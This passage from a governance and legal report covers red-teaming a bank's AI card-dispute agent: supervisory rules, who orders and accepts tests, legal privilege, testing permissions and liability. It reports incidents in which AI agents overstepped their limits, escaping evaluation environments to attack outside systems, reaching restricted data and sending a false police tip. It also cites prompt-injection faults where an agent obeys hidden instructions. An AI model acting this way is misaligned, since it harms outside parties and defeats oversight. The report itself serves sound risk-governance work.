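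A month after Xiao's report, Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, revised the Federal Reserve's instructions. Examiners must now assess the auditors' check of a repair before relying on it, and they can do their own check if the bank has no internal audit function, its auditors are ineffective, or the auditors haven't checked the repair. This answers part of the worry, but examiners still cannot keep a matter open to see whether a repair lasts, and must issue a new criticism if it fails later.

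Closing a finding once auditors confirm the repair is risky for agents. A bank might stop its dispute agent from obeying hidden instructions, have its auditors confirm the repair, and close the matter. Six weeks later, the developer could update the model and the weakness could return. If internal audit had also run the original test, one department would have found the fault, confirmed the repair and satisfied the supervisor, and nobody independent would have checked its work.

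Guynn and Williams also give banks a reason to look for their own faults. If a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally make a non-binding observation instead of issuing a matter requiring attention. A head of model risk could cite this to persuade a manager who would rather not know what a red team might find.

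### Dividing the work for the card-dispute agent

The following division of responsibilities is this report's analysis, and no supervisor requires it. It assumes a large bank that runs the agent itself on a rented model.

| Decision | Who makes it or does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the test | Head of model risk, before launch and after material changes | Gains nothing from an early launch |
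| Sets the scope | Model risk, with required cases from security and compliance | Card staff can add cases but can't remove any |
| Pays | The risk department, from a budget the board's risk committee approves | The card department can't shorten the test by cutting its funding |
| Runs it | Security staff or outside specialists for attacks; validators and compliance staff for ordinary disputes | No single team has all the skills |
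| Receives the findings | Model risk, security, compliance and card operations at the same time; the risk committee for serious findings | Nobody can soften the report before others see it |
| Can block release | Head of model risk | The card department would be judging its own project |
| Accepts the remaining risk | The executive in charge of cards, in writing and within a limit set by the board; above it, the risk committee | The person who gains from the agent should also answer for it |
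| Orders a retest | Model risk, after a repair, a material change or a warning from monitoring | The team that repaired the agent may think one clean run is enough |

The bank should keep the power to block a release separate from the power to accept risk. The head of model risk decides whether the tests were good enough and whether the agent meets the bank's minimum conditions, such as never sending a customer's file to the wrong merchant. If both are true, the card executive decides whether the savings justify the remaining risks. A head of model risk who also made the executive's decision would be running part of the card business, and an executive who could make both decisions might approve an agent that had failed.

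Security staff should still be able to suspend the agent in an emergency without asking anyone. The model risk team should have to agree before anyone restarts it, since the emergency may have exposed something the tests missed. The general counsel may also order tests, for example when the bank expects a lawsuit.

### Small banks, vendors and companies outside finance

The division changes when a company lacks some of these departments or doesn't run the agent itself. The retailer in the last column has an agent that refunds customers for returned goods.

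| Decision | Small bank | Agent run by a vendor for a large bank | Retailer with no model risk department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the test | Chief risk officer | Model risk, using rights in the contract | Head of security |
| Sets the scope | Chief risk officer, with advice from the tester | Model risk; the vendor can exclude only other customers' systems | Security and customer service together |
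| Runs it | An outside firm | The bank's testers, or a firm both sides accept | Security or an outside firm for attacks; customer service for ordinary returns |
| Receives the findings | Chief risk officer and the board | The bank and the vendor at the same time | Security, customer service, the agent's owner and the finance director |
| Can block release | Chief risk officer, unless the board overrules | Model risk, by having security withhold access to the bank's systems | Finance director |
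| Accepts the remaining risk | Chief executive, within the board's limit | The bank's card executive, never the vendor | Chief operating officer, within the board's limit |
| Orders a retest | Chief risk officer | Model risk, after a notice from the vendor or a warning from monitoring | Head of security |

A small bank may struggle to find a tester without a conflict of interest. It might already pay one firm to audit its accounts and another to do its internal audit, and US rules stop the same firm from doing both at insured banks with $1 billion or more in assets. The internal audit firm shouldn't run the red-team test either, for the same reason an in-house auditor shouldn't. A bank with $2 billion in assets could therefore need a third firm. It could reduce the cost by sharing a test with other banks that use the same agent, then testing only its own settings.

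When a vendor runs the agent, the bank's purchasing staff shouldn't be the only people who receive its test reports. They often know the vendor best, but they negotiated the deal and may not recognise a weak test. The contract may also take longer to negotiate than the bank expects. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that negotiations are slower because AI suppliers vary in how well they know what regulated firms must do. Several suggested that the central bank bring suppliers and regulated firms together to agree minimum standards.

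The retailer has to divide responsibility among departments that already have other jobs. Its finance director sets payment limits and would notice refund fraud, so they are a reasonable choice to control the launch. But if the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the company's figures improve for a while, so the finance director has little reason to investigate. The head of customer service should therefore be able to report unfair results directly to the chief executive or the board.

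### Naming a person or approving each action

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Policy and Guidance Topics* states that a bank's board can delegate daily operations but remains responsible for the consequences of imprudent policies. SR 26-2 gives boards little help in carrying out that responsibility because, as Orrick notes, the agencies replaced the detailed board duties in the 2011 guidance with general principles.

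British law also holds individual managers responsible. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) dates the regime to 2016 and describes its aim as reducing harm by making individuals accountable after the financial crisis. When a firm breaks a regulator's rules, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that area if it can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It is hard to know which steps are reasonable for an AI agent. A manager who launched the dispute agent after a two-day test by an inexperienced team could claim to have tested it.

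Parliament's Treasury Committee has asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA's own Mills Review, on AI in retail finance, leaves the regime as it is. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI and to publish examples of good and poor practice. According to Freshfields (2026), the review predicts growing pressure on the regime as AI systems start acting on behalf of firms and consumers.

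*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think a responsible person matters more than a human check on every output. In June, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does (Seers, 2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that accountability rules more sophisticated than the current ones may be needed.

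The numbers for the dispute agent support Breeden's case against approving every action, but they don't justify dropping approval altogether. If the agent handles 1,000 cases a day with 40 significant steps in each, checking all 40,000 steps at 30 seconds each would take about 333 hours a day, or 48 people working seven hours each. Checking one proposed refund per case for three minutes would take 50 hours, or about seven people. A bank might find that worthwhile for the first few months, or permanently for larger refunds. Prior approval can also stop a customer's file from leaving the bank, whereas a named manager can only answer for the leak afterwards.

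Making one person answerable for an agent's failures helps most if it leads that person to ask for better tests. This requires power over the agent. A manager who can't see the red team's report, delay the launch or switch the agent off can't prevent harm, and the bank may just be choosing in advance whom to blame.

The bank also has to name the right person. The card executive could answer for how the dispute agent treats customers, and the senior manager for model risk could answer for whether the tests were adequate. A single head of AI who answered for every agent would know less about card disputes than the card executive, who might then treat a wrong refund as the AI office's problem.

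## What the legal function must decide

The general counsel may order a test of an AI agent because the bank expects a lawsuit. Some lawyers also want to direct routine tests, so that customers who later sue can't read the results. A thorough red-team exercise leaves a detailed record of what the testers tried, what worked and what the company did about it. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke warned in 2024 that companies that fear this record have a reason not to write findings down.

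### Two kinds of protection

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, made to obtain or give legal advice. If a communication also has a business purpose, most US courts ask which purpose was the main one. An outside red team's report can be privileged if the lawyer needs it to understand the technical facts.

Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because of litigation. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *District court finds cybersecurity forensics report is not protected work product* sets out the two-part test that federal courts use in Virginia and nearby states. Litigation must have been a real likelihood when the company created the document, and the company must show that it wouldn't have created essentially the same document without that prospect. Even if a document passes the test, an opponent can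 obtain the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent another way without undue hardship.

Most tests before launch would not qualify for either protection. If the bank's policy requires a red-team test of the card-dispute agent, the bank would run it whether or not anyone was likely to sue, and copying a lawyer into the emails would not make it privileged. Eichen and colleagues think privilege would probably apply to a test that counsel directs in order to advise on compliance with particular laws, but no court had ruled on AI red-teaming when they wrote. A test of whether the agent unlawfully rejects claims about unauthorised payments would have a reasonable chance of being privileged, but a test of its general accuracy would not.

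Testers can also lose protection through the tools they use. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a public AI tool were not privileged. Inside Privacy's *AI and legal privilege* reports that the tool was not an attorney and the exchanges were not confidential. Morrison Foerster's *Privilege in the Age of AI* adds that no lawyer had directed the work. A red team working for counsel has a stronger claim to protection, but a tester who pasted its findings into a public chatbot would still risk losing confidentiality.

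### The Capital One report

In 2019 an intruder gained access to data on 106 million people who had applied to Capital One, a large US bank. The bank already had a contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant to handle such breaches. After the breach, according to Hunton's *Forensic report deemed not privileged*, the bank, its outside law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do much the same work under the law firm's direction.

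Mandiant sent its report to the law firm, which passed it to Capital One's legal department and board. Another law firm, Willkie (2020), notes that the report also went to about 50 employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm. Capital One paid part of Mandiant's bill directly and later relabelled the cost as a legal expense.

Customers who had sued the bank asked for the report. On 26 May 2020, Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered Capital One to hand it over, and according to National Law Review's *District court decides Capital One forensic report dispute*, the district court upheld the order on 25 June. Lawsuits were clearly likely after such a breach, so the outcome depended on the second part of the test. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* explains that Capital One had not shown it would have gone without a substantially similar report if nobody had sued.

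According to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure ordered of data breach incident response report prepared for outside counsel*, the court took the wide distribution as evidence that the report mainly served business and regulatory purposes, but did not treat it as automatically giving up protection. Faegre Drinker objects that the ruling creates a poor incentive, because Mandiant's existing relationship with the bank counted against protection. After a breach, a company might hire an unfamiliar firm even when one that already knows its systems could work faster.

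The decision concerned only work product, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. But Hogan Lovells places it among several cases in which judges examined breach reports sceptically, so a bank shouldn't treat it as an isolated ruling. If the same firm red-teams the dispute agent every quarter, a new letter from a lawyer is unlikely to protect the next report.

### Sharing findings with supervisors

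A company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to an outsider usually waives the privilege, so it can no longer withhold the document from others. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 Ninth Circuit ruling that such a disclosure waives privilege as to everyone. Mondaq's *Disclosure of privileged communications and work product to regulators* describes an earlier case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that it had been obliged to give documents to a defence audit agency. The court still called the disclosure voluntary, because the university had chosen to become a defence contractor.

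Congress made an exception for bank supervision. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), anyone can submit information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor, a foreign banking authority or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau during a supervisory or regulatory process without waiving privilege against anyone else. A bank could give the OCC its lawyers' report on the dispute agent and still withhold it from a customer who sues. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* describes a companion provision that lets federal agencies share such material with one another without waiving privilege.

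The statute preserves only privilege that already exists, so it would not have protected Capital One's report, which did not qualify for work-product protection. It also doesn't preserve the bank's privilege against the supervisor that receives the document. Its list of recipients does not include outside auditors, AI developers, insurers or state attorneys general, so a bank needs separate advice before sharing privileged findings with them.

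Lawyers disagree about whether examiners can demand privileged material. JD Supra's *What's privilege got to do with it* maintains that bank regulators can question in-house lawyers fully and examine their records. *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view. Mondaq notes that the OCC's own rules for enforcement actions exclude privileged documents from what the agency can obtain, but an ordinary examination is a different process. It is safest for the legal department to assume that examiners will ask for privileged material and that 1828(x) reduces the risk of providing it.

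### Is privilege worth seeking?

The main argument for privilege is that it makes clients more candid with their lawyers. The Supreme Court has described the privilege's purpose as encouraging clients "to make full disclosure to their attorneys". An engineer who expects a plaintiff to read every message may describe a serious fault vaguely, or discuss it only by phone. A lawyer who doesn't know about the fault can't advise the bank to stop the agent or compensate customers.

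The steps that protect privilege also make it harder to repair the agent. Eichen and colleagues recommend having as few recipients as possible and disclosing little or nothing to regulators and the public. But engineers need to see the trajectory to find out why the agent leaked a file, internal auditors need to check the repair, and the developer may have to retrain the model. If only three lawyers know that the email agent obeys hidden instructions, another department could build an agent with the same weakness.

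Privilege can also hurt the bank's defence. A bank can't normally show a jury the favourable parts of a privileged report and withhold the rest. If it wants to argue that independent experts found the agent safe, it will probably have to disclose what else they found.

Privilege does not hide the underlying facts. A customer's lawyer can ask an engineer under oath whether the agent obeyed hidden instructions, even if the engineer learned this only from a privileged report. The agent's ordinary logs are business records that exist regardless of what the lawyers do. For routine tests before launch, privilege would therefore slow repairs and give the bank doubtful protection. The case for privilege is much stronger after a serious incident, when lawyers need to work out what the bank owes and to whom.

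### A two-track arrangement

After criminals stole customers' payment data from the US retailer Target, the company ran two investigations, one for business purposes and one under outside lawyers who were preparing legal advice. A court protected the second. Eichen and colleagues suggest the same separation for AI red-teaming, which might work like this for the dispute agent:

| | Business track | Legal track |
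|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the agent safe to use, and what needs repair? | Has the agent broken the law, and what might the bank owe? |
| Who orders it | Head of model risk | Outside counsel |
| Who tests | The bank's usual red team and validators | A different firm, hired by counsel under a letter stating the legal purpose |
| When | Before launch and after material changes | After a serious incident, or when a particular law is in doubt |
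| Who sees the results | Everyone who needs them for repair or oversight | Lawyers and the few people who must act on the advice |
| Likely protection | None | Privilege, if the bank keeps the tracks separate |

This costs more because the bank pays two sets of testers, and it works only if the business track does real testing. If a bank sent all its difficult tests to the lawyers and left the validators with easy ones, it would have no ordinary record of the agent's worst faults, and a judge might conclude that the "legal" tests were really the bank's normal safety checks. Internal audit can check for this without reading privileged reports by comparing which agents each track tested and when.

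Sometimes the legal track will find a dangerous fault first. The bank should have a standing rule requiring counsel to tell the engineers the bare facts the same day, for example that the agent sends an address when a merchant's attachment contains a request for one. The lawyers can keep their analysis of the consequences confidential. Since a plaintiff could obtain the facts anyway, the bank loses little by passing them on.

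### Permission to test

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. A bank can authorise attacks on its own systems, but it can't authorise them on behalf of the developer, the cloud company that hosts the agent, or a merchant.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files or systems that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. A tester who only breaks a developer's terms of use is therefore less likely to commit a federal crime, though the Court left open how far a contract can determine what is off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a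 state prosecutor or a company from bringing a case.

Breach of contract is the more likely problem. AI developers' standard terms often forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what many red-team tests try to do. If the developer's software detected the attempts and suspended the bank's account, the live dispute agent could stop working too. In an open letter in March 2024, AI researchers asked developers to promise that they would neither sue good-faith testers nor suspend their accounts. A bank should get both promises in writing, along with terms on several other matters:

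| Contract term | What it should settle |
|---|---|
| Permission | Which attacks the testers may run, from which accounts and on which dates |
| Containment | Who keeps the test away from outside systems, and who confirms this before it starts |
| Access | Which logs and settings the testers receive, and how long the developer keeps them |
| Change notices | How much warning the bank gets, and whether permission covers the new version |
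| Incident reports | What counts as an incident, and how many hours either side has to report it |
| Sharing | The bank's right to send findings to supervisors and auditors |
| Losses | Who compensates outsiders, and whether a cap applies |

The last term deserves particular attention because vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to the American Banker piece on unanswered questions. The piece also reports that since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. If the bank pays the developer $20,000 a month, the cap is $240,000. The bank would then lose at least $960,000 to the fraud ring that won $1.2 million in false refunds, even if the developer was entirely at fault.

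### Tests that harmed outsiders

A bank's contract with its developer doesn't bind the people a test might hurt. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was evaluating them and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and notes that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company.

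California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state argues that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier warning signs, broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has given investigators little detail. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

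OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says that since the incident it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Four non-profits make wider claims in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

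None of these allegations has been proved in court. It is settled that a company can owe compensation if its carelessness injures outsiders. It is much less certain that an escaped AI test counts as a public nuisance, a doctrine that developed around harms such as blocked roads and pollution. It is also unclear whether a company "intentionally" accesses a computer, as the misuse law requires, when its agent does so without instructions. Someone suing for negligence wouldn't need to prove that intent.

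Anthropic reported less serious events on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites during evaluations and internal use. In some cases they reached restricted data or submitted a form they should not have. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model told a local police department it might have information about a homicide.

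Anthropic said the impact was minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A false tip can waste an investigator's time even if it does no other harm, and the police department had never agreed to take part in a test.

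Responsibility is harder to divide when two companies run a test together. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. A contract clause on containment could settle which company pays, but an injured organisation could still sue either or both.

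Harm can also take a long time to discover. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found no other case as severe. A bank that deletes its test logs after three months could not have carried out that search, and might never learn that it owed someone an apology or compensation.

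Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how, in the days after the break-in, OpenAI came under pressure to explain what happened and promised to publish a technical report once its review was complete. A company that expects to publish its findings should commission that part of the review outside privilege from the start, because publishing extracts from a privileged report could expose the rest.

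### Known faults and missing tests

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff normally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that the company failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused harm the law compensates. In many states, a customer who has a contract with the bank and has lost only money can't sue for negligence, so a wrongly refused refund is more likely to lead to a claim for breach of contract or under payment law.

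If the bank knows about a fault and doesn't repair it, that knowledge is strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Some US judges weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability of harm times its size. Suppose testers show that the email agent can give a thief control of a customer's account. A confirmation code sent to the customer's old phone would cost the bank $50,000 to set up. Without it, there is a 5% chance that customers lose $3 million. The expected harm is $150,000, three times the cost of the repair, so not repairing the fault looks careless. If the bank consciously ignored a serious danger, a jury in many states could also award punitive damages.

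A missing test is weaker evidence because many US courts don't treat a failure to test as a separate wrong. In those courts, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the fault and led the bank to prevent the harm. Ten attempts would probably have exposed an attack that works 20% of the time, but would have had only a 3% chance of exposing one that works 0.3% of the time. In the second case, the bank could argue that testing would probably have made no difference.

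The bank can't rely entirely on the defence that few other banks red-team their agents. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs then carried none. A civil court could reason the same way about agents that move money, even while bank examiners look for generally accepted standards.

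Liability under consumer-protection law depends more on how the company treats customers and what it tells them. A bank that advertises a "rigorously tested" agent without testing it has probably deceived people. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If the bank knows that its email agent wears customers down until they give up on fee waivers, its own mystery-shopping report could help prove that the practice is unfair.

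These rules are settled in outline, but their application to red-teaming is largely a prediction from older cases about products and data breaches:

| What the bank did | Probable effect in a negligence case | Probable effect in a consumer-protection case |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault, repaired it and retested | Evidence of care, but not a complete defence | Helpful, unless the bank overstated the results |
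| Found the fault and left it | Strong evidence of foreseeable harm | Evidence that the practice was unfair or that assurances were misleading |
| Never tested | Matters if a reasonable test would have prevented the harm | Matters mainly if the bank claimed to have tested |
| Found the fault in a privileged test and left it | The report may stay secret, but staff can still face questions about the facts | The same, and the bank can't easily cite the test in its defence |

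Plaintiffs already use companies' internal warnings in this way. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation among the claims. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The allegations are unproven and concern harm to chatbot users, but a lawyer suing a bank over its agent would also ask for internal warnings.

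Companies that deploy AI can't expect to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The award was small and the decision doesn't bind US courts, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent that gives customers wrong answers about refunds.

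The legal department therefore needs to see every serious finding that the bank decides not to fix. The card executive who accepts the risk should record the reason, the temporary safeguards and the date of the next review. Suppose the bank cuts the dispute agent's refund limit to $50 while it waits six weeks for the developer's fix. A dated record of that decision would help show reasonable care, whereas an open ticket left unanswered for six months would help the plaintiff. Once the bank expects a lawsuit, it must also keep the relevant trajectories and test records, even if they are due for deletion.
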